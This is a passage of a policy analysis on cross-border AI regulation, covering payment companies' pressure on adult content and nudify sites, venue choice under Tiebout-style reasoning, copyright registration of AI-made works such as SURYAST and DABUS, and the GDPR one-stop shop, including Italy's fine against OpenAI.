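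### Payment firms as censors

Civil-liberties groups argue that payment companies should not decide what people may publish. FIRE, an American free-speech group, points to a Mastercard rule against anything Mastercard thinks may damage its reputation. It also quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that such companies lack the "skills, expertise, or position" to judge online speech. ACLU (2023), a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Mastercard's rules for adult content, cites a survey in which one in six sex workers had lost a credit card or had an application refused.

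A payment company's incentives lead it to drop lawful sellers along with illegal ones. Suppose a processor earns $3,000 a year from each of 100 sellers of adult images and believes that one of them sells something illegal, which would cost it $1 million. The 100 sellers bring in $300,000, so the processor does better to drop them all than to keep them all. Keeping only the 99 lawful sellers would bring in $297,000, so checking all 100 is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2,970 per seller.

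Events in July 2025 fit this pattern. The campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving game shops that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Four days later, one such shop, Steam, banned "certain kinds of adult content", according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. Itch.io, a smaller shop, removed all its adult games to keep using Stripe and PayPal, according to Biometric Update's *Should payment processors dictate online safety compliance*. Fight for the Future's petition *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games* says the removals significantly affected LGBTQ+ work and independent developers.

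In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denies that it evaluated any game or required any restriction, and says "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Steam and Itch.io both blamed their payment processors for the restrictions. All of them could be telling the truth, because processors and banks stand between the card network and the store and may interpret the network's rules cautiously. If so, a developer whose lawful game was removed has nobody to appeal to.

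The US government has also objected. In March 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Visa in a letter (FTC, 2026) that refusing law-abiding customers over their political or religious views may be illegal. A footnote extends the warning to companies that act against Americans at a foreign government's demand. An American card network that drops an American AI company to satisfy the EU could therefore face an investigation at home. It would run less risk if it blocked only payments from European cardholders. The warning may not change much, since a proposed American rule on banks' "reputation risk" would still let banks make business decisions about customers (PC Gamer, *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games*). PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) describes two FTC cases with the opposite effect, which increase the risk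 for processors that know too little about their merchants.

The best answer to the censorship objection is to have a court decide, under a public law, what intermediaries must cut off. Ofcom's orders work this way, and a site that offers fake nudes of real people without their consent is a much clearer target than a game that offends campaigners. However, Griffiths says that the court process does not allow particularly quick action, and suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom impose urgent interim measures itself. That change would bring back some of the risk of over-removal.

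### Replacement by smaller firms and cryptocurrency

Ding and colleagues describe current efforts against fake nudes as whack-a-mole, with a new app quickly replacing each one that disappears. ISD thinks a few decisions by Cloudflare, Google or the domain seller Namecheap could disrupt much of the trade, but that operators could quickly switch providers. Operators are already changing how they take payments. Some nudify sites show a familiar card checkout that settles in cryptocurrency behind the scenes. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits "dealers" to take customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

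Those who favour pressure on intermediaries can accept all this and still expect the displacement rate to stay below 1. The dealers charge a commission that an ordinary shop doesn't pay, and some customers will not buy cryptocurrency or send money to a stranger. Operators disguise cryptocurrency payments as card checkouts, which suggests they fear losing those customers. Lawful sellers bear similar costs when payment companies exclude them. 404 Media reports that sex workers barred from Stripe end up on services that take a far larger share of their income.

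Nobody has yet properly tested whether acting on intermediaries works against nudify sites, because most intermediaries have kept serving them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months, and attributed the steady traffic partly to the technology companies that still worked with them. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited sites could still be reached from Germany and Italy on 2 December 2026, the first day of the ban, and that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google. About a sixth of the sites' 38 million visits in October came from the EU, so they could lose a sizeable market if regulators turn to those companies.

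App stores have gone further. ISD's searches easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer turned them up. This shows that the two companies can quickly make such apps harder to find. The searches don't measure how many users went to a website instead, and more than half of the visits to the ten largest nudify sites already come from people who go straight to the address.

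## The case that choosing a venue is legitimate

Defenders of venue choice argue that not everything that crosses a border has escaped a rule. On their view, a designer who registers her poster in a friendlier country has accepted that country's law in place of her own, and differences between countries are useful because people can choose among them. The economist Tiebout developed the theory behind this view in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) to explain how towns could find out which public services people want.

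### Competition between jurisdictions

People have a reason to understate how much they value a beach or a police force if the government will tax them according to their answers. Tiebout argued that their choice of where to live shows what they want more honestly, much as a purchase does. If towns offer different mixes of services and taxes, a parent can choose one that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer can choose one with a public course. Merging the towns under one policy could leave some of these people with services they did not choose.

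The model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from, and that no town's policy helps or harms people in another. Tiebout did not think real towns fully met these conditions. He pointed out that a town is worse off when its neighbour enforces the law badly, and he accepted that where such effects are large, "some form of integration may be indicated". He gave the state police and the FBI as examples of integration. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) defends the theory anyway, on the ground that economists still learn from the theory of perfect markets although no market is perfect.

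The assumptions fit AI less well because the thing that moves is often not a person. In Tiebout's model, a family lives in the town it picks, pays taxes there and uses the schools. An AI company can move its head office while the people its product affects stay where they are. A fair test of any venue choice is therefore who is harmed if the looser rules turn out badly. If it is someone other than the chooser, it matters whether that person could see the rules and stay away.

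The chatbot company in the earlier example saves €3 million a year by moving instead of complying. If the looser rules cause €5 million of harm to its users, the move produces a net loss of €2 million, but the company still moves because the users bear the harm. If the harm were €2 million, the move would produce a net gain of €1 million, although the users would still be worse off. A company that had to compensate its users would stay in the first case and move in the second.

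The *Centros* case, about the British company that wanted a Danish branch, is an example of passing the test. Its Danish owners had formed it with £100 of capital, at a friend's home address, to avoid Denmark's minimum of 200,000 kroner. Having so little capital put creditors at risk, but the European Court of Justice reasoned that they had fair warning, because the company presented itself as English, and that they could decline to lend. Danish officials objected that public creditors cannot demand guarantees as a bank can. The judges replied that Denmark could pass a law giving public creditors that power, which would interfere less than refusing to register the company. *Centros and the Internal Market* (2019) argues that the court could have decided the other way.

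### Respecting another country's choice

Under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Britain, Ireland and New Zealand have also passed laws on who counts as the author of such works. Defenders argue that when a parliament has decided to protect these works, a foreigner who registers one there is using the law as written.

The argument does well on who bears the burden of a copyright. A copyright normally applies only in the country that grants it, so the people who lose the freedom to copy the picture mostly live there and can vote to change the law. People elsewhere lose something only if the owner uses the foreign certificate against them, as the designer did over her competitor's poster.

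The argument fails where no one made a choice about AI. Canada's copyright office issues certificates for online applications instantly and "does not verify ownership, or any other particulars", according to CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa. CIPPIC is asking a Canadian court to remove or correct an entry that lists an AI app as co-author of a picture called *SURYAST*. The other listed author, the Indian intellectual-property lawyer Ankit Sahni, replies that the registrar has decided rigorous examination is unnecessary and that judges should defer to that decision (Sahni, in *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*). But that decision was about how to run a register, not whether Canadians want AI systems to count as authors.

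Countries also make their own choices about copying for training. The Delhi High Court has decided the first Indian case on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright, a claim by the news agency ANI against OpenAI (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026, *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*). The harm from these choices can reach further than the harm from choices about registration. If a country allows developers to copy anything on the web, a foreign novelist's books may end up in the training data, though she had no vote on the rule and cannot keep her work out of that country. Defenders can answer that her own country's courts may still act against what the model produces there, as the Munich court did against Suno's songs. That protects her from copies of her work, but not from new novels that compete with it.

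### Test cases

Sahni made *SURYAST* by giving the app RAGHAV his photograph of a sunset, van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to copy, and a number that set how strongly to apply that style. He then applied to register the picture in India, Canada and the United States, with mixed results, and calls the applications "legal test cases". He told Chaturvedi in *A.I. Paintings* that his inspiration was Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey.

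Abbott runs the Artificial Inventor Project, which seeks patents and copyrights for the output of DABUS, an AI system built by the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler. Abbott (2023) said in written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee that he led or managed cases in 17 foreign jurisdictions for free, partly to prompt debate and get guidance on whether the law protects AI-generated work.

Neither man hid the AI, so "laundering" describes what they did poorly. The Artificial Inventor Project argues that people should label AI output as such, to promote candour and protect the standing of human authors. Hiding the AI would have been easier, because patent offices generally do not challenge the inventor's name that an applicant gives. People have claimed since at least the 1980s to hold patents on AI-generated inventions, but according to WIPO (2019), the UN's intellectual-property agency,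 none had disclosed the AI's role in the application.

The clearest ruling so far came from India in August 2026, on a picture by the AI system DABUS. The registrar found that a work made by AI can be original enough for copyright, but that DABUS, which is not a legal person, cannot be its author. In the University of Surrey's *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works* (2026), Abbott called the ruling an important first and summed up the finding as "The use of AI does not, by itself, make a work unoriginal." He attributed the rejection of the application to "a separate procedural issue", the naming of DABUS as author.

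That description is generous, because the registrar did decide whether an AI can be an author, which was the question the application raised. According to the order, "The law recognizes the mastermind behind the creation of the work", and the mastermind was Thaler (Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*). But Abbott has a point that a corrected application might succeed. He says his side had offered to name Thaler as author while explaining that AI made the picture. The registrar rejected the application after Thaler declined to change the author's name unconditionally. Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court, with Sahni among his lawyers, and the next hearing is due in March 2027 (Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*).

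Sahni's own filings have clarified less. Managing IP's *US Copyright Office’s latest AI ruling misses the mark* points out that Canada never assessed his application on its merits and that India tried to withdraw the registration it had granted. The American office gave reasons for refusing him but did not explain how much human creativity would have been enough. Sahni also submitted his Indian certificate to a parliamentary committee, which in 2021 recommended reviewing India's patent and copyright laws to take account of AI (Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork*). The committee's report gave no details of the registration, so the certificate's influence is unclear.

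CIPPIC calls Sahni's motive "principled, but misguided" and says he wants to force countries to confront the question of AI authorship. It also argues that the Canadian entry is a misleading precedent that creates uncertainty for artists. The entry does burden others, including CIPPIC, which had to go to court after the copyright office refused to change the register. But the burden is small. Sahni said in July 2025 that he had not sued anyone over the picture, and a Canadian certificate creates only presumptions that a defendant can rebut.

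His filings therefore pass the test, as do Abbott's. A seller who used the same kind of certificate to get a competitor's listing taken down would fail, because the competitor would have to disprove a claim that no official had checked.

### One regulator by design

The EU intended companies to deal mainly with one data-protection authority, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. A paper from the Council of the EU (2013), written while the law was still under negotiation, described it as an advantage for businesses that would also make enforcement more consistent. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, lobbied for it, and its *Policy position on the One Stop Shop Mechanism* (2016) argues that a single regulator would cut bureaucracy, give companies legal certainty and better protect citizens' rights.

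A company that runs its European business from Dublin and answers to the Irish authority is therefore using the law as its drafters meant. But a company cannot pick any regulator it likes, because "the GDPR does not permit 'forum shopping'", according to official guidelines quoted in Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*. The company must actually manage its data processing in the country it names, and it may have to show a regulator where it takes those decisions. A friend's home address, which was enough for Centros, would not be enough here. A company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the one-stop shop and must deal with the authority in every member state where it is active.

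The ICC's argument supports having one regulator, but it does not show that companies should be able to influence which one they get. The EU authority that Brito Bastos and Pałka propose would spare companies the same paperwork.

If the lead authority is lenient, users across the EU bear the consequences. An Austrian user can complain to the Austrian authority, but she has no vote in Ireland and probably does not know which authority leads. She could stop using the service, though that is difficult if her friends or employer depend on it. The choice of venue is legitimate only to the extent that the lead authority enforces the law as firmly as the Austrian authority would.

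### Archives of removed models

Websites such as CivArchive list AI models that hubs have removed and link to copies people can still download. Their defenders say that hubs often remove lawful models because payment companies object to them. Tensor.Art, for instance, restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). They compare these archives to libraries that keep books shops refuse to sell.

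The best evidence for this defence comes from a study critical of archives. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 listings on eight sites for image models that advertise something the main hubs prohibit or restrict, counting copies separately. Of these, 935 recreate real people, 1,105 offer sexual content involving minors, 949 depict coerced or illegal sexual acts, and 9,065 infringe intellectual property. Together, these groups make up at most about half of the total. Much of the rest is pornography of invented adults, which is legal in some countries and banned in others. Any harm from those models falls mostly on the people who choose to use them. The count probably understates the harmful share, because the researchers classified models by what their listings advertise.

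Some uploaders hide what their models do. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, its users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". A separate website identifies the person each file depicts and links to it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found two models of Vladimir Putin, which people could use for satire, but the vast majority depict female celebrities. Some of those depicted were minors when the source pictures were made, and Hugging Face left some models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them (*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025)).

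A woman shown in a fake nude did not choose the venue, may not know it exists and cannot leave it. CivArchive publishes no content policy or takedown procedure, so she has no clear way to object. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a 4chan community that makes fake nudes and found that 98.7% of the sexual models its members shared came through one archive. Of the models shared through it, 63.0% had been deleted from their original site at least once. These figures cover one abusive community, so they do not show what most of the archive's visitors want, but they do show that the archive keeps undoing removals that protect real people.

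An archive could preserve most of what its defenders value while refusing models of real people who have not consented, perhaps with an exception for political satire, and taking down others on request. The defence of archiving holds for a model of an invented character that a hub dropped to please a payment card company, but not for a model of an actress or a classmate who did not consent.

### Learning from differing rules

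If some countries protect AI-generated work and others do not, legislators can compare the results before they commit themselves. Abbott made such a comparison for the Senate, noting that Israel and Austria do not require a patent application to name an inventor and that South Africa had granted patents naming an AI.

But Abbott's argument to the senators was mainly about competition. He warned that refusing patents on AI-generated inventions put the United States at a "major disadvantage" against countries that allow them. A legislature that acts on such a warning copies the more permissive rule before anyone knows whether it works. A country competing for AI companies may also pass some of the harm on to people abroad, whereas Tiebout's towns compete for residents who will live with the results.

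Learning also requires each rule's effects to stay roughly where the rule applies. Suppose one country requires age checks on companion chatbots and its neighbour does not. If teenagers in the first country use the neighbour's chatbots, that country's figures for harm to teenagers will look no better, and legislators may wrongly conclude that age checks are useless. A destination rule would make the comparison fairer, and the neighbour could still choose not to require age checks.

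## Does a copyright registration obtained in one country count in another?

A copyright registration is evidence in the country that issued it and has almost no legal effect elsewhere. A judge in another country applies that country's copyright law to the work and would normally reach the same result without the certificate.

### How copyright crosses borders

Under the Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that more than 180 countries have joined, copyright arises when an author creates a work. Member countries cannot require foreign authors to register or complete any other formality first. A novelist in Ghana therefore owns copyright in Japan as soon as she writes a chapter.

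The Convention also requires national treatment, which means each member must give authors from other members the rights it gives its own. If someone in Osaka copies the chapter, a Japanese court will treat the novelist as it would a Japanese author. Japanese law decides whether copyright exists, what it covers and what she can recover, because the Convention leaves these questions to the country where an author claims protection. As an exception, many countries stop protecting a foreign work once its copyright has expired at home.

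A designer therefore cannot rely at home on another country's more generous copyright law. If India protects her AI-made picture, she can stop people copying it in India, but at home she gets only what any local designer would get for the same picture, which may be nothing. One country's refusal to protect a picture doesn't bind other countries either, so a picture that anyone may copy where it first appeared can still be under copyright abroad.

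Courts occasionally use foreign law to decide who owns a work. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), an American appeals court applied Russian law to decide who owned some Russian newspaper articles, and American law to decide whether a New York newspaper had infringed them. A designer who asked an American judge to accept her as owner under a foreign rule on AI output would still need a work that American law protects. In *Bridgeman v. Corel* (1999), a New York judge applied American law to a British picture library's photographs of old paintings and found that they were not original enough for copyright.

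Copyright infringement is also territorial. In November 2026 Canada's Federal Court struck out a claim by four authors against Meta because the copying took place in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026).

### What a certificate proves at home

Canada, India and the United States all keep copyright registers, but their officials do very different amounts of checking.

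| | Canada | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the claim | Nobody | The registrar, who can raise objections and hold hearings | Examiners, who normally receive a copy of the work |
| What the certificate proves | That copyright exists and the named person owns it, unless someone shows otherwise | That the details on the register are correct, unless someone shows otherwise | That the copyright is valid, unless someone shows otherwise, if the owner registered within five years of publication |
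| Other effects | An infringer cannot plead ignorance of the copyright | Few, because registration is voluntary | Owners of American works must apply before suing, and late registration costs any owner some remedies |

CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant* points out that the Canadian copyright office never sees the works it registers, because it refuses to accept copies. The Canadian copyright lawyer Howard Knopf (HPK, 2026) says he could register a roll of toilet paper bearing an AI-made picture of Donald Trump for $63. He quotes a 2021 Federal Court decision that such certificates "may not be strong evidence" of copyright or ownership.

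A certificate shifts the burden of proof to whoever challenges it, as CIPPIC stresses. But in an infringement suit, Canadian law presumes that copyright exists and that the author owns it, even without a certificate. The certificate therefore adds little for someone who can show that she made the work.

In India, copyright is automatic and registration creates prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that a court accepts until the other side rebuts it (Goel, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *Intellectual Property 2026*).

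An American certificate matters more in practice. Without timely registration, an owner cannot claim statutory damages (fixed sums that do not depend on proving a loss) or legal fees, even for a foreign work. The US Copyright Office also asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material, and it can cancel a registration. In 2022 it registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book, without knowing that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. When it found out, it cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement but not the individual pictures.

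### SURYAST in three registries

*SURYAST*, a sunset picture that Ankit Sahni made with the app RAGHAV, is the best available comparison because he tried to register it in all three countries.

India's copyright office considered *SURYAST* first. Sahni had applied to register two AI-made works, and the office rejected the one that named RAGHAV as sole author. In November 2020 it registered *SURYAST*, which named both Sahni and RAGHAV as authors, according to Managing IP. On 25 November 2021 it sent Sahni a withdrawal notice asking about RAGHAV's legal status. On 1 December 2021 Canada's automated system issued a certificate for *SURYAST* that also listed both as authors.

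The US Copyright Office refused to register *SURYAST*. After its first objection, Sahni asked it to drop RAGHAV and list him as the sole author (Managing IP's *Weekly take*), but the office's Review Board upheld the refusal in December 2023. The Board would not treat RAGHAV as an assistive tool like a camera, and it regarded Sahni's choices of inputs as ideas, which copyright does not protect (Knowing Machines' *Registration of "SURYAST"*). By then *SURYAST* had been on two foreign registers for at least two years, but those registrations did not help him.

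Sources disagree about whether *SURYAST* is still registered in India. iNFOnews' *Can AI be an author?* calls its status unclear, while Chawla, in *Ankit Sahni's AI "Co-authored" Artwork Denied Registration by US*, wrote after the American decision that it was still registered. Chawla is very probably right, because the office's notice started the withdrawal process but did not complete it. Sahni replied that the Copyright Act gives the registrar no power to withdraw a registration once granted, and that the registrar would have to petition a high court (Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*). The office has removed an entry through a high court before. Its *Public Notice* (2018) announced that it had cancelled the registration of the artwork *PORSHE JEWELS* to comply with an order of the Delhi High Court. CIPPIC's memorandum, whose account of the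 facts Sahni accepts, describes *SURYAST* as still publicly listed in 2025.

The entry would be hard to defend now that the same office has refused to register DABUS as an author. In its refusal, the office also held that the register cannot contain details it has found to be legally wrong. A high court correcting the entry might remove RAGHAV and leave Sahni.

### CIPPIC v Sahni

CIPPIC filed its challenge to the Canadian entry in July 2024. It wants Canada's Federal Court to delete the entry or, failing that, to remove RAGHAV from it, and to declare that nobody owns copyright in the picture.

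CIPPIC argues that Canadian copyright requires human skill and judgement, and that Sahni supplied only ideas. Its evidence includes affidavits in which Sahni and Raghav Gupta, who created the app, state that the AI performed the "interpretation" of the inputs and that a user may not be able to control the result. *The Starry Night* was an obvious choice of style, since many tutorials for this kind of software use it as their example.

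Sahni replies that he used judgement in taking the photograph, with the sky filling the upper two-thirds, and in choosing the painting and the strength of the effect. He compares the result to a Jackson Pollock painting, which has copyright although Pollock could not control where every drop landed. He also argues that an author need not be human, because Canadian law already accepts companies as the makers of films. He says Parliament should decide whether AI can be an author.

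The Pollock comparison supports Sahni's own claim more than RAGHAV's, because Pollock's paint isn't credited as a co-author. The film comparison is weaker because a film company is already a legal person that can own property and sign contracts, and an app isn't. India's registrar gave much the same answer when Stephen Thaler raised the point on behalf of DABUS.

Sahni's position in Canada also conflicts with what he says in the United States. In May 2026 his company sued the US Copyright Office in California. According to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026), he says he authored the image because he used his own photograph to prompt the tool. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) quotes his claim to have supplied "the baseline creative elements". In Canada, his memorandum states he "cannot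 claim to be the sole author". The same image can have different authors under different countries' laws, but the US Copyright Office could still quote his Canadian account of how little the user controls.

He may not need to win either case to stop people copying *SURYAST*. He owns copyright in the photograph, and anyone who copies *SURYAST* also copies whatever remains of the photograph in it.

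In June 2026 the court allowed Music Publishers Canada (2026), a trade association, to intervene, and the association filed its arguments on 15 July. It argues that only a human can be an author, but that courts should decide case by case whether a person who used AI contributed enough. No one had reported a ruling by early December 2026.

The court may never reach the question of AI authorship. Only the registrar or an "interested person" can ask it to correct the register, and Knopf argues that an interested person must have a stake in the copyright, as an owner, licensee or defendant would. CIPPIC answers that nobody with such a stake has any reason to challenge the entry, so it would stand forever. MBM's *Blacklock's Reporter v. Attorney General of Canada, 2026 FCA 56* (2026) describes a ruling that courts cannot issue declarations when the parties have no live dispute. That ruling weakens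 CIPPIC's case for a declaration more than its case for a correction, because the Copyright Act expressly lets the court correct the register.

The certificate has had some influence outside the courts. CIPPIC lists articles by several law firms that present Canada as one of the first countries to register a work with an AI co-author. Readers could easily conclude that a Canadian official had considered the question and accepted that an AI can be an author.

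### Thaler and DABUS

Thaler's copyright claim is harder to accept than Sahni's because Thaler says DABUS made *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with no human choosing its final form. He lists DABUS as the author and himself as the owner.

The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The judges noted that American copyright law assumes an author who can own property, has a lifespan and a nationality, and can sign documents (ThePrint's *If AI creates, who is the author?* (2026)). In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, which left the refusal standing but was not a ruling on the merits, so courts elsewhere in the country can still disagree. The California court hearing Sahni's case also faces a different question, because he says a human did contribute.

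Thaler applied for registration in India in May 2022, a few months after the US Copyright Office's final refusal. India's rule on computer-generated works made it a better prospect. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, sets out the registrar's reasoning.

The registrar separated two questions that American law treats together. One was whether the picture was original, which in India means that it must not be a copy and must show a minimal degree of creativity. He found that it was, because its composition was not predetermined by the inputs and nobody had shown that it reproduced an existing work. The office had earlier objected that a neural network merely completes statistical patterns. The registrar replied that this describes how the picture was made, not whether it is creative.

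He chose Thaler as the author because Thaler had built DABUS, trained it on his own photographs, written descriptions of them, chosen thesaurus entries and started the process.

If DABUS had been named as the author, it also could not have transferred the copyright in the picture to Thaler. In India the author is normally the first owner and must sign a written assignment to pass the copyright on, and DABUS cannot own or sign anything. The registrar also noted that someone who wanted to license the picture could not tell from the register who had the right to grant permission.

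The order strongly implies that Thaler could file again under his own name, but he is pursuing his appeal to the Delhi High Court instead. If he does obtain Indian copyright, printers will need his permission to sell the picture in India but not in the United States, where he published it in St. Charles, Missouri.

The order helps ordinary users of image generators less than headlines suggest. The registrar limited it to the facts of the application and said that owning or designing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces. Authorship requires a sufficient link between the person and the particular work. The designer in the earlier example, who typed one sentence into someone else's generator, contributed far less than Thaler did.

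Thaler has also sought patents that name DABUS as the inventor in 18 jurisdictions, and only South Africa has clearly granted one. Its patent office checks that an application is in order but does not examine whether the invention deserves a patent, so the 2021 grant, like Sahni's Canadian certificate, is weak evidence that the law accepts an AI as an inventor. Patents, like copyrights, have effect only within national borders. Britain's Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in 2023, and Canada's Patent Appeal Board later called the idea of an AI inventor a "radical departure" from the law, according to Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada*.

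Both men kept filing in other countries after a refusal or objection in one. But they were campaigners who wanted test cases, so their filings are weak evidence of whether refusals push ordinary applicants abroad.

### Where the law itself protects AI output

An applicant gains more from a country whose law protects AI-made work than from one that merely fails to check.

Britain has protected computer-generated works since 1988. If a work has no human author, the law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author and protects it for 50 years. It is unclear whether that person is the user of an image generator or the company that built it. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a judge ruled that the author of the images shown on screen during a video game was the game's designer, not the player. A work without a human author may also fail to qualify because British courts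 now ask whether a work reflects its author's own free and creative choices. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that proposed abolishing this protection unless there was good evidence for keeping it, but the protection remains law until Parliament repeals it.

Chinese courts have no special rule for AI-generated images and look at how much the user contributed. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court found that a man owned copyright in a portrait he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because he had entered dozens of prompt terms and adjusted the settings until he was satisfied. The court ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to apologise and pay him 500 yuan (about $70). In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer could not produce records of her creative process.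 These lower-court decisions do not bind other courts, but they suggest that saved drafts would help a Chinese claimant more than a registration certificate.

Since 2023, Ukrainian law has granted a separate 25-year right in images and other objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct creative contribution. The right belongs to the program's owner or licensed user and does not depend on registration. It is the least portable of these rights, because the Berne Convention covers authors' works and these objects are not authors' works. Other countries are therefore probably not obliged to protect it.

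### One poster copied in three countries

Suppose the designer is Canadian. She types one sentence into an image generator, publishes the resulting poster on her website and pays $63 for a Canadian certificate. A print company then sells 1,000 copies each in Toronto, London and Chicago without her permission.

| | What the Canadian certificate does | What the court would ask | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
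| Toronto | Makes the company disprove her claim | Did she use skill and judgement? | She probably loses once the company shows that she typed one sentence |
| London | Almost nothing | Did she make the arrangements necessary for the poster, and is it original? | Uncertain, but her best chance |
| Chicago | Almost nothing | Did a human create the poster's expression? | She loses |

Her best chance is in Britain, which did not issue the certificate and has no copyright register. In Chicago, she could sue without registering, because the poster is a foreign work, but she could not satisfy the human authorship rule. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output. If a Canadian court were as generous as India's registrar, she might win in Toronto, but that would not change the result in Chicago.

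If she had drawn the poster by hand and used AI only to remove a smudge, she would own the copyright in all three countries without registering anywhere.

### Certificates and online marketplaces

A weak certificate is more likely to work with a marketplace than with a judge, because marketplace staff handle many complaints quickly and do not decide ownership. The designer could send her certificate to a website that sells the print company's posters and ask it to remove them.

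In the United States, however, she would not need it, because the law that protects hosting companies from liability for their users' infringements does not require a complainant to have a registration. She must identify the work and state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. If the seller objects, the host generally puts the listing back after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. A complainant who knowingly misrepresents that something infringes can be liable for the seller's losses.

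A foreign certificate might still influence a marketplace employee or frighten a small seller into not objecting. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because marketplaces usually publish the number of complaints but not the documents submitted with them. A marketplace that asks for proof of ownership could easily guard against this by checking whether the issuing office examines applications. It would then treat a Canadian certificate as the applicant's own statement.

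## Does choosing a data-protection regulator change the outcome?

A company that chooses its data-protection regulator can change who decides a case, how long the decision takes and which country's courts hear the appeal. It has less influence over the final fine, because authorities in other countries can push it up. The choice also affects what authorities abroad can do. Under the GDPR, Italy's authority must normally hand a case to Ireland's once Ireland's takes the lead, whereas a US court can ignore a Canadian copyright certificate.

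### How the one-stop shop works

Suppose a company that sells a romantic-partner chatbot opens its European head office in Dublin. An Austrian user complains to Austria's data-protection authority that the company trains its AI on her conversations.

1. The authorities work out where the company has its main establishment. This is normally its central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides why and how it uses personal data.
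2. The authority in that country becomes the lead authority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore takes over the case, and the Austrian authority stays involved because the case affects people in Austria.
3. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities involved.
4. They have four weeks to object, with reasons. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it sends out a revised draft and they get two more weeks.
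5. If it rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. The Board initially needs a two-thirds majority and has a month, or two in complex cases. Its decision binds the Irish authority, which must then issue the final decision within a month.

A company chooses its regulator when it decides where to put its head office. If it chooses Ireland, the Irish authority then controls what to investigate and how quickly, because the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for a draft decision. Other authorities can strengthen a weak draft, but they cannot object until the Irish authority produces one. The company will also challenge any Irish fine in Irish courts.

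Other authorities can take emergency action. In July 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertising at people in Norway based on their behaviour. That October, at Norway's request, the Board told Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

In an opinion of February 2024, the Board said that a company's central administration in the EU counts as its main establishment only if that office makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to carry them out. Zallone (2026) points out in *L'Europa val bene una birra* that a company cannot use the one-stop shop if executives in California make those decisions. Other authorities can reject a company's account of where it makes these decisions.

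### ChatGPT between Rome and Dublin

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without an office in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards, according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data-protection authority.

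On 30 March the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. These included explaining how it trained its models on personal data, letting people object, asking users their age and running an information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. It bought newspaper space for the campaign without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected strongly.

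OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault. On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. On 15 February the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that OpenAI had already told users the subsidiary would take charge of their data on that date.

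The Garante carried on with its case. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month media campaign. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to report the March 2023 breach to it;
- trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data;
- told people too little about how it used their data;
- failed to set up systems to verify users' ages;
- failed to run the campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

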